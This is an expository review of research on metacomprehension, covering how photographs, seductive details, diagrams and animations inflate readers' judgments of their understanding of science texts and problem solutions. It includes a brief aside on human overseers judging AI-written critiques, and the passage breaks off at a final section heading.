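# How illustrations, interesting details and formatting make readers overestimate what they have understood

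## How readers judge their own understanding

Metacomprehension is a person's awareness of how well they have understood what they read. Psychologists have measured it since the 1980s, mostly by giving college students texts about science, and have usually found that students are poor at it. A photograph of a lightning bolt, for example, can make readers surer that they understand how lightning forms, even though it shows nothing about the air currents, ice and electric charge that explain it. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Serra and Dunlosky in which students who got photographs of lightning strikes with their text predicted higher test scores than students who got the text alone, but learned no more.

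The standard procedure dates back to Maki and Berry in 1984 and Glenberg and Epstein in 1985. People read several texts, estimate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. The estimate is called a *comprehension judgment* (also a judgment of learning, or JOL). Researchers ask for it in different ways. In *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals*, undergraduates who had just read about the digestive system predicted how many of five test questions they would get right and rated from 1 to 10 how well they could explain the path of food through the body to a friend.

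### Inference from cues

Koriat (1997) argued in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* that people cannot inspect the strength of a memory. They infer it, often without noticing, from any available information that tends to go with good performance. This is the *cue-utilization* approach, and any information used this way is a *cue*. The more obvious account, which Koriat called the direct-access hypothesis, is that people look into their memory and read off how much is there. That account does not explain how a photograph could affect their judgments.

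Koriat worked with word pairs and not with texts. The students studied a list of pairs, estimated for each pair how likely they were to recall the second word when given the first, and then took the test. Koriat sorted the possible cues into three classes:

- Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as how closely the two words of a pair relate in meaning.
- Extrinsic cues belong to the conditions of study or to what the learner does, such as how often a pair appears or how long it stays on the screen.
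- Mnemonic cues are the learner's own experiences, such as how easily a word comes to mind.

A feature of the material can affect learners' judgments of their own learning in two ways. Learners may apply a belief about the feature ("I saw this one twice, so I'll remember it"), or the feature may change how studying feels, and they then judge by that feeling. A photograph could in principle work either way, through a belief that pictures help or through a sense of ease, and researchers still disagree about which.

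In Koriat's four experiments, the difficulty of a pair had similar effects on judgments and recall, but repetition and longer presentation raised recall more than they raised judgments. This counts against direct access, since a person who could read the strength of a memory ought to notice when extra study has strengthened it. Defenders of direct access can reply to some mismatches that recall also depends on things other than the strength of the memory at the moment of judging. A result from Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, which Koriat cites, is harder for them to explain. Students studied related word pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but had given higher judgments to the related ones. They seem to have judged by how well the words fitted together and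 given too little weight to how much they had studied.

Participants in word-pair experiments judge what they know with moderate accuracy, because many cues do go with later recall. The approach implies that accuracy depends on the cue. *Drawings as Diagnostic Cues for Metacomprehension Judgment*, by Thiede, Wright and colleagues, describes a way to measure this using two correlations across a set of texts. The correlation between the cue and the test score measures how informative the cue is, and the correlation between the cue and the reader's judgment measures how much the reader relies on it. A cue misleads when the second correlation is high and the first is near zero, as would be the case for the lightning photograph if readers trust it.

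### Memory for the words and a model of the process

A text is more than a list of pairs, and a reader can remember much of it without understanding it. Metacomprehension researchers have therefore combined Koriat's approach with the psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory of comprehension, in which a reader builds several representations of a text at once. The surface level holds the exact words. The textbase holds the meaning of the individual sentences. The *situation model*, or mental model, connects the sentences to one another and to what the reader already knows, so the reader can infer things the text doesn't state.

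The explanation of lightning in *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, Heiser and Lonn, 2001) illustrates the difference. College students watched it as a 140-second narrated animation. Moist air warms over a warm surface, rises, cools and condenses into a cloud. The cloud extends above the freezing level, so the top contains ice crystals. Droplets and crystals begin to fall when they grow too large for the rising air to hold up. Rising droplets collide with falling ice, producing electric charge. Negative particles sink to the bottom of the cloud, while most of the positive ones rise to the top. A path of negative charge, the stepped leader, then moves down in steps and meets a positive leader coming up from something like a tree or a building. Negative charge rushes down the path, producing little light. Positive charge rushes back up it, and this return stroke is the flash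 people see.

Mayer and colleagues gave students two kinds of test. In the retention test, students explained in writing how lightning works, and scorers counted how many of eight main ideas each explanation contained. The transfer test had questions that the narration did not answer, such as "Suppose you see clouds in the sky but no lightning, why not?" One acceptable answer is that the top of the cloud may not reach the freezing level. A student can remember the sentence about the freezing level perfectly and still miss this answer, because it requires seeing that without ice the droplets have nothing to collide with, and so no charge forms.

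Readers who want to know whether they could answer such a question need evidence about their mental model. A *representation-based cue* is evidence of that kind: the reader tries to explain the process, or to connect two steps of it, and notices how the attempt goes. The attempt need not succeed. As Wiley and colleagues point out, a reader who tries to explain lightning and gets stuck at the stepped leader has learned something true about their own understanding. A *heuristic cue* comes from somewhere else, for instance from interest in the topic, familiarity with it, the length of the text or the presence of pictures. It can be right by luck. A bored reader may well score badly. But it does not depend on what the reader has managed to build from this particular text. (The feeling that a text reads smoothly is an awkward case. It does come from the experience of reading, but Wiley and colleagues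 count it among the less reliable cues, since smooth reading doesn't require a good model.)

Thiede, Griffin and colleagues (2010), in *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use*, asked students which cues they used to judge their comprehension. The analysis covered 106 college students, 32 of them from a remedial reading course. In each session, the students read five texts, rated their comprehension of each from 1 to 7, wrote down what they had based their ratings on, and answered ten multiple-choice inference questions per text. One student, for example, explained a low rating by saying that Beethoven is boring. For each student, the researchers then correlated the ratings with the test scores across the five texts. A correlation of 1 means the ratings put the texts in the same order as the scores, and 0 means the ratings did not predict that order.

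In the condition with no extra task, students who mentioned only features of the text, such as its length or difficulty, averaged −0.03. Students who mentioned only their interest or prior knowledge averaged 0.19, and those who mentioned only how much they could remember averaged 0.20. Those who mentioned only whether they understood the text or could explain it were the smallest group and averaged 0.71. The typical figure in this literature is about 0.27.

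The gap is large, but the students chose their own cues, and people who think about explaining may differ from the rest in other ways. The students may also have misreported which cues they used, as Thiede and colleagues acknowledge. Thiede and colleagues cite an experiment that gives better evidence that the cue matters. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede told readers to explain each part of a text to themselves as they read, and accuracy in that group was 0.63.

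Memory is also a better cue to understanding after a delay. Thirty students in the 2010 study said that they relied on memory both when they had summarized each text immediately and when they had summarized it after a delay. Their average correlation was 0.25 with immediate summaries and 0.67 with delayed ones. Memory for exact wording fades quickly, so what a person can still recall later comes more from the situation model. If the test is a quiz on details, though, memory for those details is a sensible cue.

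### Diagrams, decoration and seductive details

How much an addition to a text can help the reader depends on how it relates to the explanation. An *explanatory diagram* shows the parts of what the text explains and how they relate. For the lightning text, it might show the cloud with negative particles at the bottom, positive ones at the top and the stepped leader moving down. Readers who compare such a drawing with their own model get a representation-based cue. A *decorative picture*, such as the photograph of the bolt, relates to the topic but contains no information that the reader needs to understand it.

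A *seductive detail* is an interesting passage or picture that is irrelevant to what the text explains. Mayer and colleagues added six of them to one version of their narration on how lightning forms. All six are about lightning but don't describe any step in its formation. In one, lightning tears a hole in a football player's helmet, burns his jersey and blows his shoes off. Others describe golfers with metal clubs and the way lightning fuses sand on a beach.

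The last two categories overlap, since a striking enough photograph is both decorative and seductive. The labels also depend on what the text is for, so nobody can classify a picture without knowing the text it accompanies. Fused sand is a distraction in an account of how lightning forms, but the main subject in an account of fulgurites, the glassy tubes that lightning leaves in the ground.

Many readers appear to judge their understanding by the *multimedia heuristic*, a rule of thumb that people learn better from text with pictures than from text alone. They seem to apply it whether or not the pictures help.

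### Three measures of error

Readers can misjudge their understanding in more than one way, and a picture may cause one kind of error without another. *Overestimation* is the amount by which a reader's judged score exceeds their actual score. *Absolute accuracy* is how close the judgments are to the scores, regardless of whether they are too high or too low. Researchers usually compute it as the average size of the gap, so a smaller number is better. *Relative accuracy* is the correlation between one reader's judgments and scores across several texts. It measures how well the reader can tell which texts they understood better.

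Take a reader with four texts and a ten-question test on each. The numbers are invented.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Average overestimation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | | |
| Judgment without pictures | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Judgment when pictures add 2 to every text | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Judgment when pictures add 2 to A and B only | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.45 |

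Without pictures the reader is one point too confident about everything but has the order exactly right. Pictures that lift every judgment by 2 triple the overestimation and leave the correlation at 1. If they lift only the two texts that the reader understood worst, overestimation is lower, at 2, but the correlation drops to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The reader now rates text A level with text C and text B level with text D. (Many studies, including the one by Thiede and colleagues, use a different correlation called gamma. It takes the pairs of texts with no ties, subtracts the share in the wrong order from the share in the right order, and here comes to 0.5.)

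In this table, the average gap between judgment and score equals the average overestimation because the reader never guesses too low. If the judgments had been 6, 7, 4 and 5, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel and average overestimation would be zero, but the average gap would be 2 and the correlation −0.6. The reader would then be neither overconfident nor underconfident on average, but would still be badly wrong about which texts to reread.

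The measures can also move in opposite directions in real data. When students in Koriat's study practiced the same list repeatedly, they became more underconfident, so their absolute accuracy got worse, but they got better at telling which pairs they would recall.

Which measure matters depends on what the reader will do next. Readers who overestimate their understanding of everything they read are likely to stop studying too soon, while readers with poor relative accuracy will study the wrong things. Thiede and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students chose which texts to reread after a first test. In the group with the most accurate judgments, students had scored an average of 27% on the texts they chose and 78% on the rest. In the less accurate groups, the averages were 43% and 53%, so much of the rereading went to texts that needed it only slightly more than the others.

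Overestimation is a flawed measure because it changes with the difficulty of the test. If harder questions lowered every score in the table by 2, the reader without pictures would overestimate by 3, just as if pictures had inflated the judgments. An experiment on pictures therefore needs a comparison group that takes the same test after reading the plain text. It also needs judgments on the same scale as the scores. Researchers can correlate a 1-to-7 rating of understanding with test scores, but they can't subtract the scores from it to measure overestimation.

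### Critiques of AI work

People who check the work of AI systems must also judge their own understanding. A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, and AI systems can write critiques of other AI systems' work. An *overseer* is the person, or a model standing in for one, who decides whether the work is acceptable. An overseer who cannot find a flaw in a long computer program alone may rely on a critique, and must then judge whether they have understood it. Like the reader of the lightning text, they cannot observe their understanding directly, and they may take a tidy diagram or a row of headings as a sign of it. The critique may also be mistaken, which was not a concern with the lightning text. How well the overseer thinks they understand the critique, how credible they find it and whether they decide correctly about the program are separate matters, so an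 overseer can misread a sound critique and still be right to reject the program.

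## Pictures that raise judgments of understanding without raising test scores

Most experiments on pictures and judged understanding follow the usual order of reading, judging and taking a test. Researchers randomly assign students to read the text with or without pictures, so a reliable difference in judgments between the groups must come from the pictures. If the pictures raise judgments but not scores on the shared test, they have made people overestimate their understanding more than they otherwise would.

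The design of these experiments limits the conclusions they support. The readers are mostly college students with little at stake, who typically get course credit whatever they score. The texts are short, from a few paragraphs to roughly a thousand words. Students also judge their understanding before they get any feedback on their answers, so the experiments measure only a first impression. Someone who reads an explanation in order to repair a pump will find out fairly soon whether they understood it, and these experiments cannot show whether a picture would still influence their judgment after that.

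### Why a group with unhelpful pictures matters

In *Metacomprehension judgements reflect the belief that diagrams improve learning from text*, Serra and Dunlosky (2010) gave college students a text about how lightning storms develop. According to *Student's metamemory knowledge about the impact of stereoscopic three‐dimensional presentations* (Dunlosky, Dudley and colleagues, 2019), the text had six paragraphs, and some students saw an explanatory diagram with each one while others saw only the words. The students judged their learning paragraph by paragraph and also predicted how well they would do on a test of the whole text.

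In Experiment 1, the students with diagrams judged that they had learned more, and they also did better on the test. They may have given higher estimates because they noticed while reading that the explanation made sense to them. Or they may have done so because they assumed that texts with diagrams are easier to learn from, and happened to be right.

In Experiment 2, Serra and Dunlosky added the group that got photographs of lightning, which did not improve test performance. If students judge their learning by how well they notice themselves understanding, this group's judgments should have been about the same as those of students who read the text alone. Instead, they were as high as the diagram group's. Better understanding can't explain this, and the most obvious thing diagrams and photographs share is that they are pictures. The photograph group therefore provides support for the multimedia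 heuristic that the diagram group alone does not. The students' stated beliefs also support it. The literature review in *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* credits Serra and Dunlosky with showing that students believe multimedia is better for learning than text alone, even when the images are unrelated to the concepts.

However, the two groups' equal judgments may have had different causes. The diagrams might have raised judgments by improving understanding, and the photographs by making the text more interesting or pleasant to read, with the two increases matching by coincidence. A belief about pictures is the simpler explanation because it accounts for both groups, but the experiment does not rule out separate causes.

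The heuristic also does no harm when the pictures improve comprehension. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025) point out in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* that the diagrams in the lightning text did not make students more overconfident, because test scores rose along with judgments of understanding.

In a study by Dunlosky and colleagues, pictures raised students' judgments but reduced their overestimation. Ninety undergraduates listened three times to a short lecture about the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain. One group saw only the names of the ventricles on the screen. A second watched a 2D video that showed each ventricle as the lecturer described it, and a third watched the same video in stereoscopic 3D. The students then predicted how many of 12 ventricles they would label correctly.

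Students who had only the lecture predicted a score of 33% and got 12%. Those with the 3D video predicted 48% and got 43%. The difference between the two groups' predictions was a Cohen's *d* of 0.81 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups; by convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The students with the video were more confident, but they also scored much higher and overestimated their scores by 5 points, compared with more than 20 for the lecture group.

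In a second experiment, Dunlosky and colleagues dropped the lecture-only group and compared the two videos. They tested some students with 3D images and others with flat ones:

| Test format | Video | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D images | 3D | 60% | 48% |
| 3D images | 2D | 51% | 43% |
| Flat images | 3D | 64% | 53% |
| Flat images | 2D | 58% | 50% |

The 3D video raised predictions significantly (*d* = 0.40) but did not raise scores significantly. Scores were still 5 points higher with the 3D video on one test and 3 points higher on the other, while predictions were 9 and 6 points higher, so overestimation was only 4 and 2 points greater. A nonsignificant difference in scores does not show that the video left learning unchanged. The same caution applies to any experiment that finds a significant difference in judgments but not in scores, and does not directly compare overestimation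 in the two groups.

### Which pictures raise judgments

Ikeda, Kitagami and colleagues (2013) found in *Neuroscientific information bias in metacomprehension* that pictures differ in how much they raise readers' judgments of understanding, which a simple belief that pictures help would not explain. Participants first judged how well they understood the topic, as a baseline. They then read a text about brain-imaging research, rated their comprehension of it and took a comprehension test. Wiley and colleagues describe the text as a short one on depression with six brain images.

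In Experiment 1, participants who got the brain images rated their comprehension higher than those who read the text alone, but their test scores did not differ. In Experiment 2, Ikeda and colleagues compared the brain images with bar graphs that presented the same conceptual information. Participants again gave higher ratings with the brain images, and test scores again did not differ. (They also found the text more credible with the brain images.)

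A bar graph is also a picture, so a rule of thumb about pictures in general cannot explain Experiment 2. Readers may have a narrower rule, perhaps that a picture of the brain helps in a text about the brain, or brain images may affect them in some other way. The effect of the bar graphs themselves is also unknown, because nobody in Experiment 2 read the text alone. The graphs might have raised judgments a little, or lowered them if some readers struggled to interpret the graphs and concluded that they hadn't understood the text.

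In 2017, Wiley, Sarmento, Griffin and Hinze sorted graphics from biology textbooks by form and function. They found mostly realistic pictures of things in a middle school textbook and mostly abstract, explanatory graphics in a college textbook. In a second experiment, before any reading took place, they measured how helpful people expected the different kinds to be, and found that expectations differed by kind. Wiley and colleagues cite the study as showing that different types of images lead to different patterns of judgments.

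An expectation formed before reading cannot come from how smoothly the reading went, so this is fairly direct evidence of beliefs about pictures. It doesn't show that these beliefs affect how much readers think they have understood after reading.

In *Picture This!*, Wiley (2019) compared photographs, diagrams, animations and sketching with the same geoscience text. The experiment was partly meant to test whether relevant images could cause *seduction effects*, in which an image is thought to distract readers from processing the important information deeply. Researchers had mostly looked for these effects with seductive details. Students who saw photographs understood the text less well than students who watched relevant animations or sketched while reading. Photographs and animations could both lead to illusions of understanding, but sketching did not.

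The result for animations is the surprising one, because the animations showed material that students needed. *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* reports Wiley's suggestion that visualizations may create a false sense of fluency. A viewer can follow an animation of a process without being able to explain why one step leads to the next. A student who has to draw the process must decide what comes next, and will notice when they don't know.

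Later descriptions of the experiment are more favorable to relevant visuals. The same review reports that diagrams and animations made no difference to absolute accuracy compared with text alone, and that only the photographs made it worse. The photographs did harm on both accounts, and the accounts are compatible if the students who read the plain text were already overconfident. The animations would then have failed to correct that overconfidence, but would not have caused it.

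Interest may be part of the reason. Students also rated how interesting they found the materials, and these ratings explained more of the variation in their judgments than anything else did. Wiley argued that students judged their understanding partly by how interested they felt. If so, a striking photograph could raise judgments even in a reader with no opinion about whether pictures help. However, the evidence is a correlation. People tend to find a text more interesting when they can follow it, so feeling that they understood may also have made students more interested.

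### Explanations of how to solve a problem

In *Is comprehension of problem solutions resistant to misleading heuristic cues?* (2013), Ackerman, Leiser and Shpigelman found that illustrations raised students' judgments of their understanding but lowered their test scores. This fall is stronger evidence that illustrations can mislead readers than a failure to find a rise would be.

The researchers chose solutions to problems as their texts, where readers ought to find it hard to misjudge their own understanding. People tend to feel that they either get a solution or don't, and they often trust this feeling, whereas an account of how lightning forms can leave them with a vague sense of having followed it.

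The undergraduates in the study first faced difficult problems. They then studied explanations of the solutions, with or without illustrations that contained no useful information, and judged how well they understood the explanations. Finally, they took an open-book test of *near-transfer* problems, which are new problems that require the same method with small changes.

An invented example, much easier than anything in such a study, shows what near transfer requires. Ten people meet, and each shakes hands once with everyone else. How many handshakes are there? The explanation is that each person shakes nine hands, which makes 90, but this counts every handshake twice, so the answer is 45. A photograph of two people shaking hands would be an uninformative illustration, while a drawing of ten dots, each joined to all the others, would be useful. A near-transfer problem might then ask how many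 matches a league of 12 teams plays if every pair meets once at each team's ground. A reader who has understood why the first solution halves the total will see that this one shouldn't, because the home and away matches are different matches, and will answer 132. A reader who has only learned the steps will halve the total anyway and answer 66, even if they can still consult the explanation.

Because the test was open-book, a failure is more likely to mean that the student did not understand the explanation well enough to use it. On a closed-book test, a student who had understood the solution might still fail because they had forgotten a step.

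As Ackerman and colleagues had expected, students tended to report either good or poor understanding, rather than something in between. This fits the idea that people feel they either get a solution or don't. Students gave higher judgments of their understanding when the solutions were illustrated, even if they were very certain, but they did worse on the transfer problems. Ackerman and colleagues describe this combination as a stronger bias than researchers had found with expository texts, which explain facts or processes.

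An illustration that adds no information could make people worse at solving problems in at least two ways. It may take attention away from the reasoning, which would be a seduction effect. It may also make students feel they have understood a solution, so that they stop studying it sooner. The inflated judgment would then be one cause of the lower score. This would be more worrying, because students would be skipping the study that might have corrected their misjudgment. Either process would lower scores, so the drop doesn't show which was responsible.

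Of the texts in these experiments, a worked solution is the most like what an overseer reads. Readers still overestimated what they had understood, even though they could check the solution's reasoning step by step and look back at it while using it.

Earlier studies had suggested that weak learners are especially prone to being misled by such cues. Ackerman and colleagues matched the difficulty of the problems to their participants' ability and found that highly able students were misled too. The earlier pattern may have arisen partly because the texts were too easy for the strong readers. A decorative picture has little chance of misleading students who understand a text completely, because their high judgment of their understanding is correct with or without the picture. It is more likely to mislead them when they can barely follow the material.

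Ackerman and Leiser (2014), in *The effect of concrete supplements on metacognitive regulation during learning*, examined more closely who is misled. Each undergraduate studied some expository texts in a base version and others in a "concrete" version with uninformative supplements, a category that includes illustrations. The students judged their comprehension, took an open-book test, and could then choose questions to answer again. Overall, they rated their comprehension higher for the concrete versions.

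Low achievers might do badly in such a task simply because of lower cognitive ability, so Ackerman and Leiser used SAT scores as a measure of ability and statistically removed their contribution. They then looked at how long students studied, how they judged their comprehension, how confident they were in their answers and which questions they chose to answer again. Students who managed these things more effectively and with more focus on the goal got higher scores. Suppose two students have the same SAT score, and an illustration makes both of them slightly overestimate how well they understand a text. If one goes back to the answers that seem doubtful and the other goes back to the first few questions on the page, only the first is likely to recover much from the mistake.

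The students in this study benefited from the open-book test and the chance to answer again, so a poor first judgment need not determine the final result. The difference between students may also have other explanations. For example, those who manage their studying well may be more motivated, and correcting for SAT scores does not remove the effect of motivation. Ackerman and Leiser also co-authored the problem-solving study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

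### Textbook illustrations that left judgments unchanged

Illustrations do not always raise judgments of understanding. In the 2025 experiment by Wiley and colleagues, 188 college students read six excerpts of about 950 words each from a geoscience textbook, on topics such as cave formation and El Niño. Some students saw illustrations with all six excerpts, some with three, and some with none. The illustrations were full-color composites from the textbook that mixed realistic pictures with labeled diagrams. Half of the students were also told to sketch the processes as they read.

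After each excerpt, the students predicted how many of five inference questions they would answer correctly. One question asked which weather conditions are best for anchovies off Peru and Ecuador. The excerpt on El Niño never mentions anchovies, so students had to combine what it said about upwelling, water temperature, air pressure and rain.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Overestimation (points) |
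|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading only** | | | |
| No excerpts illustrated | 54% | 41% | 14 |
| All excerpts illustrated | 50% | 34% | 16 |
| Half illustrated: plain excerpts | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Half illustrated: illustrated excerpts | 42% | 34% | 8 |
| **Reading and sketching** | | | |
| No excerpts illustrated | 49% | 41% | 8 |
| All excerpts illustrated | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Half illustrated: plain excerpts | 56% | 39% | 16 |
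| Half illustrated: illustrated excerpts | 57% | 45% | 12 |

(Rounding accounts for the differences that are off by a point.)

Students were overconfident on average in every condition, but illustrations had no consistent effect on their predictions or their overconfidence. Some influences on judgment, such as font size, show up only when the same person sees both versions and can compare them. Students who got illustrations with only half of the excerpts could make that comparison, and they still predicted about the same scores for illustrated and plain excerpts. Sketching raised test scores but did not reduce overconfidence on average, so the benefit that Wiley found for it in 2019 did not fully carry over.

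When Wiley and colleagues asked the students, all but eight said that they learn better from text with images than from text alone. This belief underlies the multimedia heuristic, but it had no visible effect on their predictions. That is a problem for the idea that readers automatically raise their judgments whenever a picture is present. A person can believe that pictures generally help and still judge a particular text on other grounds.

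These students had a good alternative to judging by the pictures. Before the main task, they read a practice text, answered two inference questions about it, and learned that the coming tests would be of the same kind. This gave them a reason to consider whether they could answer questions about how and why. The experiment was also not large enough to rule out a small effect. With about 60 students in each of the all-illustrated and unillustrated conditions, and predictions this spread out, a true average increase of four or five points could have gone undetected.

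Wiley and colleagues also note that the materials differed. The experiments on lightning and on brain images each used a single short text with a picture every few sentences. Judgments did not rise in the studies that used longer texts with one conceptual illustration each, including those by Jaeger and Wiley and by Jaeger and Fiorella. Cardwell and colleagues showed people only the names of objects, with or without a photograph, and the photographs raised people's judgments of how well they knew how the objects work. Perhaps pictures influence judgments more when there is less text to judge by.

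That explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments differ in many ways besides the density of pictures, including the topic and what students knew about the test. Ackerman and Leiser's study also complicates it, because their students read more than one text and still judged the illustrated kind to be more comprehensible. Their supplements were uninformative, whereas the geoscience illustrations were relevant and complicated. A complicated diagram can make one reader feel that they understand everything and another feel lost. Wiley and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. In their view, an image may help, harm or have no effect on a particular reader's comprehension, and the reader's opinion of it may not match its effect. Average judgments could then stay level while many individual judgments moved up or down.

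## Whether pictures make it harder to tell well-understood texts from poorly understood ones

A student with six chapters to revise and only one evening has to choose which to reread. If she is equally overconfident about all six, she can still choose the right ones, because she still ranks them correctly. Her choice depends on relative accuracy, which is the correlation within one reader between judgments of understanding and test scores across several texts. The experiments on lightning and on brain images used one text each, so they are of little help here.

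The four-text example implies that pictures won't change the correlation if they raise every judgment by the same amount. So if readers add a point or two whenever they see a picture, because they believe pictures help, illustrating every text should make them overconfident but no worse at choosing what to reread. If relative accuracy falls even when every text has a picture, the pictures must affect judgments less evenly. They might raise some judgments more than others for reasons unrelated to understanding, or draw readers away from better cues.

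### Photographs and schematics

Jaeger and Wiley investigated this in 2014 in *Do illustrations help or harm metacomprehension accuracy?* In the first experiment, as Wiley and colleagues describe it, students read six texts on different topics. One group got a decorative image with each text, such as a photograph of lightning, another got a simple schematic of the process the text described, and a third got no images. The students with decorative images had lower relative accuracy than those with no images, while the schematics made no difference.

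Cunnane's *Research corner*, a short item for teachers, quotes two explanations from Jaeger and Wiley for the drop in accuracy. Students may believe that multimedia improves comprehension, or the images may have "seduced" them into relying on the images too much. Every text in the decorative condition had a picture, so the first explanation could account for the drop only if readers trust some pictures more than others. There is evidence that they do. Wiley and colleagues report that in the 2017 study of biology textbook graphics, people expected explanatory diagrams to help them only if the diagrams included realistic elements. They also expected more help from images they found more interesting. If a reader rates their understanding of a text three points higher because of a spectacular photograph, but adds nothing for a dull one, they may misjudge which text they understood better.

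In an earlier conference abstract, *Seductive Images and Metacomprehension of Science Texts*, Jaeger and Wiley (2010) reported that both conceptual and seductive images improved comprehension compared with no images and tended to make the texts more interesting. But the seductive images reduced relative accuracy, meaning that students were worse at telling which texts they had understood.

It is more surprising that the schematics didn't help, since comparing a schematic with their own mental model should give readers a representation-based cue. In Jaeger and Wiley's second experiment, schematics improved relative accuracy when students were also told to explain each text silently to themselves. These students were more likely to report basing their judgments on comprehension. Schematics seem useful for checking understanding, but students don't use them that way unprompted.

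*Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* describes a 2011 report in which Jaeger and Wiley used more detailed instructions. Students explained to themselves what each part of an image meant, asked themselves questions about its arrows, and thought about how it connected to the text. Their average correlation was 0.58, about twice the usual 0.27. The comparison group, which saw decorative images and considered whether they were useful, did significantly worse. Because the groups differed in both pictures and instructions, the comparison can't separate their effects.

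### Judging a test, an explanation and a drawing

The four studies in *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* tested conceptual diagrams without asking students to explain them. Studies 1a and 1b used six biology texts on body systems, such as the renal and lymphatic systems. Studies 2 and 3 used six chemistry texts, on topics such as gas laws and the collisions that lead to reactions. Each student read four of the six texts. In the picture condition, each page had a diagram at the bottom. The diagrams repeated information from the text, and no test question depended on them.

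After each text, students in the first three studies predicted their score on a five- or seven-question test, rated how well they could explain the process to a friend, and rated how well they could draw it. The researchers expected diagrams to distort the drawing rating most, because someone who has just looked at a diagram may feel able to draw it.

Study 1a took place online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers excluded 90 of the 253 students, over a third of the sample, which left 163. Of those excluded, 54 spent less than 20 minutes on the whole study, 25 had taken part twice and 11 did not finish. *Instructional Visuals Affect Students' Judgments of Drawing When Learning from Science Text* (Jaeger and Fiorella, 2021), an earlier report of the study, gives the averages. Students with and without diagrams both scored 50% on the inference tests. Those without diagrams had predicted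 50% and those with them 55%, a difference just short of significance. Drawing ratings were significantly higher with diagrams, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.1.

Relative accuracy was lower with diagrams for all three judgments. It was 0.16 instead of 0.34 for explaining, 0.16 instead of 0.32 for the test, and 0.02 instead of 0.33 for drawing. Only the drop for drawing was significant on its own. When Jaeger and Fiorella analyzed the three judgments together, they found a significant drop overall, but its size did not differ significantly between judgments, so the results don't establish that diagrams harm drawing judgments more than the others.

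In Study 1b, 55 new students reported what they had based their judgments on. Excluding those who had rushed left 47. The study had no comprehension test, so it can't show whether diagrams led anyone to misjudge their understanding.

Study 2 switched to chemistry and took place in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 62 students and excluded 14, mostly because they had taken two or more college chemistry courses. The remaining 48 were enough to detect only large effects. Neither scores nor any of the three judgments differed significantly between the groups, but the students with diagrams judged themselves less accurately. Their test predictions were off by an average of 29 points, compared with 21 for plain text, a difference just short of significance. Their drawing judgments were off by 30 points instead of 23, which was significant. Since average judgments and average scores were about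 the same in the two groups, the diagrams can't have made everyone more confident. Judgments in the diagram group must have been more scattered, with some too high and others too low.

Study 3 was meant to give a conclusive answer. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 125 students to detect a medium effect, recruited 126 and kept 115. They dropped the explanation judgment and added a drawing test, because the earlier studies had compared drawing judgments with scores on multiple-choice questions. For the text on collisions, for instance, students drew the molecules before, during and after an effective collision, without looking at the text.

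| Effect of diagrams | Study 1a (biology, 163 students) | Study 2 (chemistry, 48 students) | Study 3 (chemistry, 115 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference test scores | No difference (*d* = 0.01) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.06) | No difference (*d* = 0.01) |
| Test judgments | Higher, just short of significance (*d* = 0.30) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.19) | Higher (*d* = 0.39) |
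| Drawing judgments | Higher (*d* = 0.32) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.09) | Higher (*d* = 0.57) |
| Relative accuracy of test judgments | Lower, not significantly (*d* = 0.27) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.14) | Lower |
| Relative accuracy of drawing judgments | Lower (*d* = 0.51) | Lower, just short of significance (*d* = 0.56) | No significant difference |

Study 3 is the clearest case of pictures raising judgments of understanding while inference scores stay the same. It also reversed the earlier pattern for relative accuracy. Diagrams significantly lowered the relative accuracy of test judgments but not of drawing judgments, for which it averaged 0.22 without diagrams and 0.08 with them. The researchers suggest that these students were less affected because they knew more science. They had taken more than twice as many college science courses as the earlier students and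 scored about 70% on the tests instead of about 50%. That might explain why diagrams didn't significantly lower the accuracy of their drawing judgments, but then it is odd that their test judgments became less accurate.

The higher drawing judgments may also have been partly justified. Students who had seen the diagrams scored slightly higher on the drawing test (*d* = 0.34, just short of significance), and their drawings looked more like the diagrams in the texts. Even so, the gap between their drawing judgments and their drawing scores was larger than it was for students who had read plain text.

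### What readers said they relied on

In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, students reported what they based their judgments on. Only two of the 210 students mentioned anything visual as a basis for predicting their test scores, but 100 did for the drawing judgment ("How well could you draw this?"). Among these, 38 of the 45 students who had not seen diagrams referred to an image they could form in their minds. Of the 55 who had seen diagrams, 48 referred to the picture they had just seen or to similar ones in textbooks. The diagrams may therefore have led students to judge how well they remembered a picture rather than how good their own mental model was.

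That account doesn't explain the test judgments in Study 3, because hardly anyone based them on pictures. Diagrams also didn't consistently lead students to use heuristic cues such as interest or familiarity. Students with diagrams reported more of these cues for their drawing judgments in Study 1b, but Studies 2 and 3 found no such difference.

Among students who read plain text in Study 3, those who said they had relied on understanding or memory had much better relative accuracy for test judgments than those who reported heuristic cues (*d* = 0.95). Among students who read text with diagrams, they had almost no advantage (*d* = 0.04). One explanation in *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* is that the diagrams gave students a false feeling of fluency. A student could then honestly report having asked "Do I understand this?" and still get a misleading answer. If so, telling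 readers to think about their understanding might not solve the problem.

However, the evidence for it is thin. The difference between the two groups was significant when measured with ordinary correlations but not with gamma. Students also reported what they had based their judgments on after the tests, and people may not know how they make such judgments. A student who mentioned understanding could have relied on interest as well.

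### When only some of the texts have pictures

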